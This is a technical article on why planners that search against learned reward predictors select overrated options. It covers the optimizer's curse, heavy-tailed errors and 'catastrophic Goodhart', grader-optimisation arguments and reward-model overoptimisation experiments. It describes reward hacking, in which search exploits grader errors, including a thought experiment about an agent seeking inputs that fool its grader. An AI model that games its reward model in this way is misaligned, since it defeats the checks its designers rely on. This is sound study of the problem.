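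A larger gap helps because, in practice, the program can't store the values exactly. In one test, the program steered a simulated bicycle towards a goal a kilometre away, making a decision every hundredth of a second. It stored values on a coarse grid. Each cell covered 36 degrees of the bicycle's direction to the goal, while a single step typically changed that direction by less than 0.18 degrees. The early policies circled the goal forever under the standard rule, but the bicycle soon reached it under the consistent rule.

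Bellemare and colleagues ran their main test on 60 Atari games, which a neural network learned to play from the screen. They changed only the update rule and trained the network ten times on each game. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than the standard rule in 37 games and lower in one. A variant that also favours repeating the previous action scored higher in 35 and lower in one. In a second experiment with longer training, the median improvement was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the variant. The averages were 27.0% and 32.5%, so a minority of games accounted for much of the gain. In *Asterix*, the score rose from about 6,100 to 12,900 with advantage learning and 19,600 with the variant.

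Bellemare and colleagues compared the networks on one recorded game of *Space Invaders* and found that both new rules had produced much larger gaps and lower, more realistic values. The standard rule tends to overestimate values because it always takes the highest of several noisy estimates, and the overestimation is greatest when the estimates are close together. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that larger gaps reduce this overestimation. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing correctly more often and how much from learning better values.

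The reward in these games was the game's own score, so the errors lay in the network's estimates of value. A bias in the reward is different, because the new rules treat the predicted reward as correct. Suppose the predictor overrates every slice of cake by 0.03. Eating cake, the wrong action, now has the highest predicted value, about 0.04, but under the standard rule it leads abstaining by only 0.0004. The consistent rule values abstaining as if the program would then abstain forever, so abstaining gets a value of 0 and the lead grows a hundredfold, to 0.04.

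A planner also can't check its choice by enlarging the gap. Multiplying the courier's original predicted gap of 0.7 by ten gives 7, but it also multiplies the effect of the errors by ten, so the threshold the gap must exceed for the firm to be certain of plan A rises from 1.4 to 14.

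## Why does search make the bias bound itself unreliable?

If no option's bias exceeds ε, the planner can't lose more than 2ε, however strong its search. But ε has to cover every option the planner considers, and a stronger search considers more of them. Each new option can raise the largest bias but can't lower it. If the firm measured an ε of 0.9 on the plans it used last year, the bias on untried plans could still be larger.

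The largest error grows with the number of options, at a rate that depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest overestimate averages about 2.5 among 100 options and 4.9 among a million. If every error is at least 1 and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x², the largest averages about 18 among 100 options and 1,770 among a million. Under either distribution, the expected average error is the same for 100 options as for a million, so a test that measures only the average wouldn't detect this growth.

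### How can a small average error mislead the planner?

Suppose a predictor is wrong by at most 0.01 on all but one option in 10,000, and overrates that one by 1. Its average error is at most 0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 0.0101. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the predictor is accurate to about 0.01.

To see how much reward the planner would lose, suppose that true rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that the predictor is equally likely to overrate an option whatever its true reward, and that the ordinary errors are small enough to ignore.

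| Options drawn at random | Chance that at least one is overrated by 1 | Average true reward of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.90 |

With an exact predictor, the chosen option's true reward would average 0.91 for 10 options and 0.9999 for 10,000. But an overrated option has a predicted reward above 1, which no other option can reach. If the pool contains just one overrated option, the planner picks it regardless of its true reward, which averages 0.5.

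The recovery at 100,000 options happens because the pool contains about ten overrated options. Their biases are equal, so they cancel when the planner compares these options, and it chooses the best of the ten. If the biases varied widely, the planner would mostly choose the option with the largest bias. And if whatever causes an option to be overrated also made its true reward 0, the average true reward at 100,000 options would be almost zero.

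The firm would have to test about 30,000 random options to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure this rare. If it tests n options and finds none, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A planner that then compares N options could still have up to about a 3N/n chance of meeting a failure. To keep that chance below 1%, the firm must test about 300 times as many options as the planner will compare, and draw them in the same way as the planner does.

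*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the average error on the data is low enough, the regret is low even in the worst case. But it also proves that for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a predictor with that error can still lead to a policy with high regret.

Both can be true because an average error of δ limits the error on an option to δ/p, where p is the option's share of the data. A small enough δ therefore keeps the error small on every option in the data. But with δ = 0.0101 and p = 1/10,000, the limit is 101, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee with this δ that no error exceeds 0.5, every option would have to make up at least 2.02% of the data, so there could be at most 49 options.

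### What is the optimizer's curse?

Choosing the highest prediction favours overrated options even when the predictor has no rare failures and its error on each option averages zero. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment rises to 1.54.

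Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative. Let â be the chosen option and a* the truly best one. Then

r̂(â) − r(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − r(a*),

because â has at least as high a prediction as a*, and at most as high a true reward. The chosen option's bias is therefore never less than the best option's bias. If the best option's bias averages zero, the chosen option's bias averages at least zero.

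A decision maker can be disappointed by the chosen option without having any reason to regret the choice. In the example with three worthless options, the decision maker loses nothing, since every choice is equally good. Gelman (2026) stresses this in *The optimizer's curse*, a post on his statistics blog. He says the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, and that the choice itself may be perfectly sensible.

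That is true when all the estimates are equally reliable, but the curse can cause bad choices when some are noisier than others. Suppose the courier firm correctly predicts that a familiar plan will bring 10, and it also has some untested plans that would each bring 8. Its predictions for the untested plans have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one untested plan, the firm wrongly prefers it 2% of the time. With ten, it chooses an untested plan 21% of the time, and with 100 it does so 90% of the time. Each time it chooses an untested plan, it loses 2. The firm does worse as it considers more untested plans, even though its predictions don't get any less accurate.

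The overestimate can also distort earlier decisions. Gelman considers a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision maker then picks one of two actions. If both actions are worth 0 and their estimates have unit normal errors, the higher estimate averages 0.56. Averaging over many situations doesn't help, because the expected error is positive in every one. For the courier, a road to a junction with ten onward routes would look 1.54 better than it is on average, while a road with a single onward route would get an unbiased estimate. The firm would then tend to send its vans toward junctions.

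Clear differences between the true rewards reduce the curse. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, so that the gap was Δ. The original paper greatly understated the disappointment because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right:

| Gap | Average disappointment, original | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
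|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 2, the half-gap condition requires all three errors to be smaller than 1, which happens only 32% of the time. The decision maker still chooses the best option 92% of the time, because most larger errors don't reverse the order. For a few well-separated options, then, random errors do much less damage than the worst case allows.

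Shared errors reduce the disappointment too. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high and too low equally often, so the average disappointment is zero.

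### When does stronger selection still find better options?

A high prediction may come from a high true reward or from a large overestimate. As the planner becomes more selective, it matters which is more common among options with extreme predictions. That depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very high true rewards and very large overestimates become rare.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a planner that accepts any option whose predicted reward is above a threshold. In the following example, true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors are independent of them. The errors either follow the same distribution or are always at least 1, with a probability of 1/x² of exceeding any x ≥ 1.

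| Planner accepts predictions above | Average true reward, normal errors | Average true reward, 1/x² errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, true reward and error have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of a high prediction. Options above a higher threshold therefore have higher true reward on average. With the other kind of error, an overestimate above 10 occurs once in 100 options, while a true reward above 10 occurs less than once in 10²³. Almost every option predicted above 10 therefore has an ordinary true reward and a large error.

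A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have a slightly stricter kind of heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true rewards, the average true reward of the accepted options eventually falls back to that of all options, so selection brings no improvement, however high the predictions are. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. If the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential and the true rewards have no ceiling, the average true reward of the accepted options rises without limit. Both results assume that the errors are independent of the true rewards.

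Many rewards do have a ceiling, and then even moderate errors can stop the improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies true rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1, with exponentially distributed errors. If the average error is 0.1, about 10% of options have a predicted reward above 1. Those options have an average true reward of 0.90, and raising the threshold above 1 doesn't change that average. Like the lamps' lifetimes, exponential errors exceed any level by the same amount on average, so a higher threshold selects larger errors but leaves the mix of true rewards unchanged. If the average error is 1, the average true reward levels off at 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 that the planner would get by choosing at random.

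El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough limit on how selective a decision maker should be when the errors may have a heavy tail. If predicted and true rewards have a correlation of ρ across all options, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of them than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and a planner that picks one option out of 1,000 would need 0.9999995.

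For normal errors this rule is far too cautious. If the errors vary a tenth as much as the true rewards, the correlation is 0.995, and the rule would keep the planner from selecting more narrowly than the top 10%. Yet El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, with normal errors, predicted and true rewards stay usefully correlated among the accepted options until the planner keeps only about one in 5 × 10²¹.

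Selection can still work when predicted and true reward are almost uncorrelated among the accepted options. With normal errors, the correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, but the average true reward keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. The average true reward is more relevant to a planner than the correlation, because the planner has to carry out one of the accepted options and doesn't need to rank the rest correctly.

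Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the new model copies the original 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer that the predictor overrates by 100,000. Its average predicted reward rises by about 100, but its average true reward hardly changes.

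The penalty for this depends on how often the original model gave such answers. If it gave them with probability 1/100,000², or one in ten billion, the KL divergence is only about 0.015. If the errors had an exponential tail with mean 1, the probability would be e^(−100,000) and the divergence about 100. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors have heavy tails, some policy can reach any given predicted reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Training may not find that policy, because the one that best balances reward and penalty may be quite different.

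### What if the error depends on the true reward?

Assuming that prediction error is independent of true reward simplifies proofs, but it is often unrealistic. A predictor may be least accurate about bad options because its training data contained few of them, or the same feature may make an option both worse and more overrated.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence for normally distributed rewards and errors. Let a be the variance of the true rewards, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance, which is negative if the predictor tends to overrate bad options. For options with a high predicted reward m, the average true reward is about

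m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the true rewards vary more than the errors, a + c is always positive, so stronger selection finds better options. Majka and El-Mhamdi make this assumption. Without it, a + c can be negative, and stronger selection then finds worse options. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so each extra unit of predicted reward lowers the average true reward by a quarter of a unit. This can happen without a heavy tail if the predictor's errors are large and tend to favour bad options.

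In their other example, the true reward is positive and the largest errors mostly occur on options with very low true rewards. The errors have a heavy tail, and as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted options falls to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, because an option must then be worse to receive a given large error. If the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x², doubling the threshold cuts the average true reward to a quarter. If it falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, the average drops to a sixteenth. Someone who measured only the tail of the errors would therefore wrongly expect the average to fall faster with the heavier tail.

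El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward, but their tail is heaviest for the worst options. Stronger selection can then make the average true reward fall without limit. Such a predictor would look equally accurate on good and bad options in the usual statistical tests.

Kwa and colleagues show that selection can also fail when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. In their example, true rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor is exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1, and has normal errors with variance 4 for the rest. Options worth 10 are far rarer than mediocre options with an error of 9 or 10, so a planner that accepts only predictions above a high threshold ends up with mostly mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues say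 the average true reward of the accepted options approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because an option worth nearly 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than an option worth 0. Either way, raising the threshold doesn't help the planner find excellent options, even though the predictor is exact for them.

To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined reward models. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, were harder to classify.

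These samples are too small to tell us much about very rare failures. If the predictor greatly overrated one text in a million, a sample of 16,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including one. The experiment also measured predicted rewards, not errors, although Kwa and colleagues argue that a light tail in the predictions makes a heavy tail in the errors unlikely.

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, stronger optimisation should keep improving true quality. But experiments with learned reward models have found that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true reward, since text that scores highly by mistake may also have features that people dislike. Two other explanations they consider possible are that a better search might reveal heavy tails, or that the reward models in those experiments had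 heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### Does it matter how the search finds its options?

A planner that draws N options at random and chooses the one with the highest score will seldom choose an extremely rare kind of option. It can choose from a group of options only if at least one draw lands in that group. If each draw has probability q of doing so, the chance that any of them does is at most Nq. For example, if the predictor overrates one plan in a billion, a planner that samples 10,000 plans will choose an overrated one at most once in 100,000 decisions on average, however large the error.

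This limit doesn't apply to a search that uses each score to decide what to try next. Suppose a delivery plan has 20 details with two settings each, and one combination of settings makes the predictor overrate the plan by 1. A random draw has a one in 1,048,576 chance of picking that combination. Suppose also that each detail set as it is in that combination adds 0.05 to the bias and changes the true reward by less than 0.05. A search that changes each detail in turn, and keeps only the changes that raise the prediction, then reaches that combination after scoring at most 21 plans.

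The shortcut depends on the predictor's errors growing gradually. If the prediction rose only when all 20 details had the misleading setting, partial progress would not raise the score, and the search could find the combination only by chance. With learned predictors, partial progress often does raise the score. A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so a program can calculate which small change would raise the score fastest, make that change, and repeat.

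Kwa and colleagues ran a search of this kind on the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, replacing tokens in a 133-token text over 1,000 rounds to increase its score. Llama 7B-chat would have produced the highest-scoring text with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so no feasible amount of random sampling could have found it. But the text scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. A model that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score at a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, which is a very small gain for such a large divergence. The search reached text far outside normal language but didn't find an enormous overestimate. It covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so a stronger search might still find one.

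The cross-entropy method combines sampling and climbing. The Nq limit for the original distribution applies to its first batch, but later batches may contain options that the original distribution would almost never have produced. The number of options scored is then a poor guide to how far the search has moved from cases like those in the training data.

### Should an agent search for the plan with the highest grade?

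Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue more generally that designers shouldn't build an agent that aims to find the plan with the highest predicted reward among all possible plans. They call the predictor a grader. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If a plan would cause the grader to wrongly predict a vast number, an agent seeking the highest grade has a strong incentive to choose that plan, even if it produces no diamonds.

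The number of possible plans makes this hard to prevent. An agent with four actions at each of 100 steps has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ plans. If only one plan in 10³⁰ fooled the grader, more than 10³⁰ plans would still fool it, and a complete search would evaluate them all.

The researchers illustrate the argument with two imaginary schoolboys. One wants to work hard, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first, they behave alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he studies how his mother rates him and finds that her ratings also depend on things unrelated to hard work. He eventually finds a strange pattern of scribbles that would make her give him a rating of ten million, when she usually gives eight or nine. The first boy may make mistakes about how to work hard, but he has no reason to look for such scribbles.

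A more careful grader would leave fewer errors to find, but the proponents doubt that anyone could remove them all. Even experts with thousands of years to study each plan might encounter one whose text confused or manipulated them. A simpler goal doesn't solve the problem either. Picking five flowers is easy to describe, but a grader still has to predict whether a complicated plan leads to five picked flowers, and some plans may deceive it. The proponents also consider the design wasteful, because one part of the system looks for ways to fool the grader while another tries to prevent this.

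One objection is that planning is too useful to give up. If a cautious designer builds an agent that doesn't search for the best plan, a rival may build one that does and outcompete it. Proponents reply that a search that mostly finds grading errors isn't an advantage, because the rival's agent would carry out plans that don't work. An agent that really wanted diamonds, and understood how such searches fail, would avoid them because they wouldn't get it diamonds. It could still plan by thinking of a few promising plans, comparing them and improving the best.

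Critics respond that this is still a search for the highest grade, only among fewer plans. Leaving out plans helps only if it removes the misleading ones, and an agent that could recognise those would already have solved much of the problem. Limits on computing time won't necessarily exclude them either, and a better planner may find more misleading plans as well as more good ones.

Another objection is that moderate selection usually works well. Suppose a program generates 10,000 realistic pictures and a face detector picks the five that look most like faces. Those five will probably all show faces, even if specially constructed noise could fool the detector, because the generator hardly ever produces such noise. The Nq limit supports this. Proponents accept that choosing among a handful of ordinary plans carries little risk, but their argument concerns a search over every possible plan.

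Critics and proponents disagree more about how much search a capable agent would need. Critics point out that people consider relatively few ideas and still fall for scams and destructive ideologies, some of which they invent themselves. An AI system that had to match the thinking of a whole society might have to search at least as widely as that society does. Proponents answer that many of these failures happen because other people deliberately construct persuasive falsehoods, which an agent wouldn't do to itself. This explains scams better than it explains people who sincerely reason their way to a harmful belief.

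Critics also compare the agent to a charity funder evaluating grant applications. Because some applications may be misleading, the funder makes the evaluation harder to fool rather than abandoning it. Proponents reply that the funder has to deal with ambitious applicants, whereas the designer of an AI system can avoid building an applicant into it.

The proponents' alternative is an agent that wants diamonds directly, but it's unclear how to train one. Suppose the training reward slightly overvalues blue diamonds. An agent that never consults a grader when it acts may still learn to favour whatever earned it more reward, including blueness. If it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it might paint its diamonds. The proponents argue that training can teach the agent to favour only things it encountered, and that it never earned a reward for painting diamonds. But a capable agent applies what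 it has learned to new situations, so the training reward's bias can still influence its choices even if it never searches for the highest grade.

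## What have experiments found when planners search against learned predictors?

To test whether a search exploits a predictor's errors, an experimenter needs a second, more trustworthy score for the options the search chooses. In most such experiments, the predicted reward keeps rising as the search gets stronger, while the more trustworthy score rises more slowly and sometimes falls.

If predicted rewards are off by at most ε, the planner's choice is never more than 2ε worse than another option it has considered. A fall in true reward of more than 2ε therefore proves that the search has found an error larger than ε. A smaller fall could result from choosing between nearly tied options.

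### How did Gao and colleagues measure the decline?

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The gold score counts as the true reward and the proxy score as the predicted reward.

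They searched in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model wrote up to 60,000 answers to a question, and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model to earn higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n sampling, the average gold score followed the curve

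d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the language model's ordinary ones. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The number α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the errors pull it down. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. If it peaked at 100 answers, for example, it would take about 5 million to make the chosen answer no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

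With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and the model moved much further from the original before that score peaked. The peak was also higher. But at any given proxy score, the two methods had fairly similar gold scores.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score the search could reach. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started from better answers and gained less from the search than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

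Normal errors that are independent of a normally distributed gold score can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues think the search reached answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better within that data but keep earning higher proxy scores after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues didn't test this interpretation.

They list the chosen answers with both scores for one question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

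| Answers sampled | Chosen answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A leaking pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A thing for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado's proxy score is about 0.7 higher than the sponge's, and its gold score is about 0.8 lower. If the two scales match, the proxy overrates the tornado relative to the sponge by about 1.5. Gao and colleagues scale the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a loss of 0.8 is hard to call a near-tie, and the planner went wrong here because of a large error in the proxy.

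This is only one question, though, and the proxy was one of the smallest, with 12 million parameters. The gold score also recovers as the sample grows, while the average over many questions doesn't. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. Gao and colleagues don't report how close the best answers were to each other for the average curves, so we can only infer that large errors caused the decline there too.

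### Does the decline still happen with newer reward models?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models and varied the amount of training data more systematically. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any number of answers.

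This peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The same relation held with softmax selection instead of best-of-N sampling, and when noise reversed about a third of the training labels. It implies steeply diminishing returns. If raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the peak by some amount, lifting it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That figure is uncertain because, for the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) fits almost as well and gives only 150 million.

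Aouad and colleagues explain the relation with a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so a planner can do no better on average than to pick the best of those 2M, whose expected reward grows roughly like √(ln M). In this model, if the predictor makes the best possible use of the data, stronger search eventually stops helping but never does harm. This explains why the gains level off, but a decline must have another cause, such as a predictor that makes poor use of its data. We can't tell from the peaks alone whether near-ties or large errors affect the choice beyond them.

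When a program can check the answers to a problem, measuring the true reward doesn't require a gold model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses 10,000 recorded answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model. Six reward models, all near the top of a 2025 ranking, scored every answer, and Yano and colleagues measured how often the highest-scored answer in a random sample was correct. The table gives the results for two of the reward models. The "hacking" rows cover only the problems that Yano and colleagues class as cases of reward hacking, where the search exploits the reward model's errors.

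| Reward model | Problems | 32 answers | 256 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | All | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | Hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion parameters | All | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion parameters | Hacking | 19.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

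Across all the problems, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers. It declined only in a group that Yano and colleagues selected because hacking occurs in it, so the lower rows can't be used to estimate how common hacking is. The steep drop at the end may also be partly due to the method. A sample of 8,192 contains most of the 10,000 recorded answers, so a single wrong answer with a very high score can decide most of the trials on its problem.

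In these experiments, the bias in predicted reward exceeds the assumed bound. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and incorrect answers a reward of 0, so no wrong answer is nearly tied with a right one. The planner chooses a wrong answer over a right one only if the prediction error is large enough to reverse the full difference of 1 between them.

Yano and colleagues also explain why the decline can come very late. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of incorrect answers are normal with a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. In small samples, the higher mean usually puts a correct answer on top. In large ones, the wider spread does the same for an incorrect answer. The highest scores of the two groups draw level at a sample size of about

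exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)].

For school-level problems answered by Llama-3-8B, the larger Skywork model gives correct answers a mean score of 6.4 (standard deviation 1.48) and incorrect ones 2.5 (2.74). The formula then gives a turning point of about 120 answers. For harder competition problems, the means are 8.3 (2.66) and 4.7 (3.46), and the turning point is about 25,000. These figures are rough because the scores aren't exactly normal and vary between problems, but they show how much a modest change in the spreads can matter. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread in about 71% of the cases they checked. If the scores were normal, accuracy would eventually fall in all of those cases, even though average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers.

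Current reward models can withstand a good deal of sampling on checkable problems compared with the results of 2022, although a correct answer is a different target from a high gold score. The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons.

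### What happens when a robot plans in a learned world model?

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze. A learned world model predicts where a sequence of movements will lead. The planner starts from random sequences and adjusts them in small steps that lower the predicted distance to the next subgoal. At 720 points in the maze, the researchers stopped this search after different numbers of steps and ran the resulting movements in the simulator to measure how far from the subgoal the robot actually ended up. The distances are squared and measured in the model's internal representation, so they are mainly useful for comparison with each other.

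The true distance fell from 25.3 before the search to 23.0 after 10 steps, then changed little: it was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the model's overestimate of progress grew from 8.6 to 16.7, so the predicted distance fell from about 17 to about 7. Most of the predicted improvement from the search was therefore error.

In a second test, they took 300 starting states and ran eight candidate sequences from each of three sources: the gradient search, recorded training data, and a generator trained to propose movements towards a given goal.

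| Source of the eight candidates | Average overestimate of progress | How often the model picked the best | True distance after the chosen sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 17.4 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements | 1.9 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 1.2 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of its own search results was no better than chance. Its average overestimate was also nine times as large on these results as on recorded movements, so an estimate of ε from the recorded movements would have been far too low for the movements that the search produced.

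But an overestimate shared by all eight candidates wouldn't change their order, so the average overestimate can't explain the poor ranking. The errors must also have differed enough between candidates to change the order, and smaller differences are enough when the candidates are nearly tied. Eight searches for the same subgoal could well end in sequences of similar quality. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the true distances varied within each set, so both premises may have failed here.

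They found that weaker search can work better over whole tasks too. When the planner started from the learned proposals, the robot reached its goal in 84.0% of runs with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. The difference between two steps and twenty is only six runs in 150, so the evidence that the extra steps hurt is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help. Giving the original planner five times as many random starting points at the lowest level of planning didn't help either, as it succeeded in 70.0% of runs, compared with 72.0% before.

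*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that use gradients with others that sample plans at random. The researchers found no evidence that their main gradient-based planner exploited the model more than sampling did, although gradients might be expected to find more of the model's errors. Every planner overestimated its return by about 2, and with a 10-step horizon the average overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19. The researchers attribute this shared overestimate to the way they fitted the value of later steps, which favours high returns. A bias of that kind largely cancels when plans are compared, so it needn't change the choice. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who strengthened a single search rather than comparing different planners at their usual settings.

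### Can stronger search help on average and still do harm?

Vision-language-action models are robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a planner that samples up to 75 candidate actions from such a controller and uses a verifier to choose one. The verifier is either perfect or has one of three kinds of error.

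Over all 60 cases, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 increased safe completion of the task from 43.8% to 47.0% with the imperfect verifiers. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 49.8%. Violations of the safety rules fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, and would have fallen to 4.5% with a perfect verifier. The imperfect verifiers therefore achieved about half of the gain in safe completion that a perfect verifier would have, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations.

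Results on some groups of tasks got worse with more candidates. In one group about human safety, the verifier overestimated how strongly the robot responds to commands. Safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a group about avoiding obstacles, results got worse between 30 and 50 candidates, then partly recovered at 75. The researchers selected these groups because they showed the effect clearly, so these results don't show how often it happens.

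For one task, placing a frying pan, they report both the predicted and the true reward of the chosen actions. When the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The average bias of the chosen action rose from about 0.115 to 0.197, which accounts for the whole increase in predicted reward. Because the verifier's error was noise in its output, larger samples of candidates contained larger overestimates, as the optimizer's curse implies.

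The true reward fell by only 0.005, though, and the robot almost never completed the task with any number of candidates. The chosen actions were nearly tied relative to errors of this size, and noise determined which one was chosen. On the human-safety tasks, the loss was far too large for the actions to have been nearly tied, at least on the runs that went from success to failure.

### Do more accurate predictors help?

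In experiments with language models, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons are equally robust to search, whether that accuracy comes from size or from data. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, accuracy with 8,192 answers was 37.3% for a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters and 39.5% for the one with 8 billion.

Results from robot planning are less encouraging. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model for an agent that moves between two rooms. The researchers divide each version's error in predicting the next step by the error from assuming that nothing moves.

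| Error in predicting one step | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|
| 0.829 | 80% |
| 0.410 | 14% |
| 0.116 | 26% |

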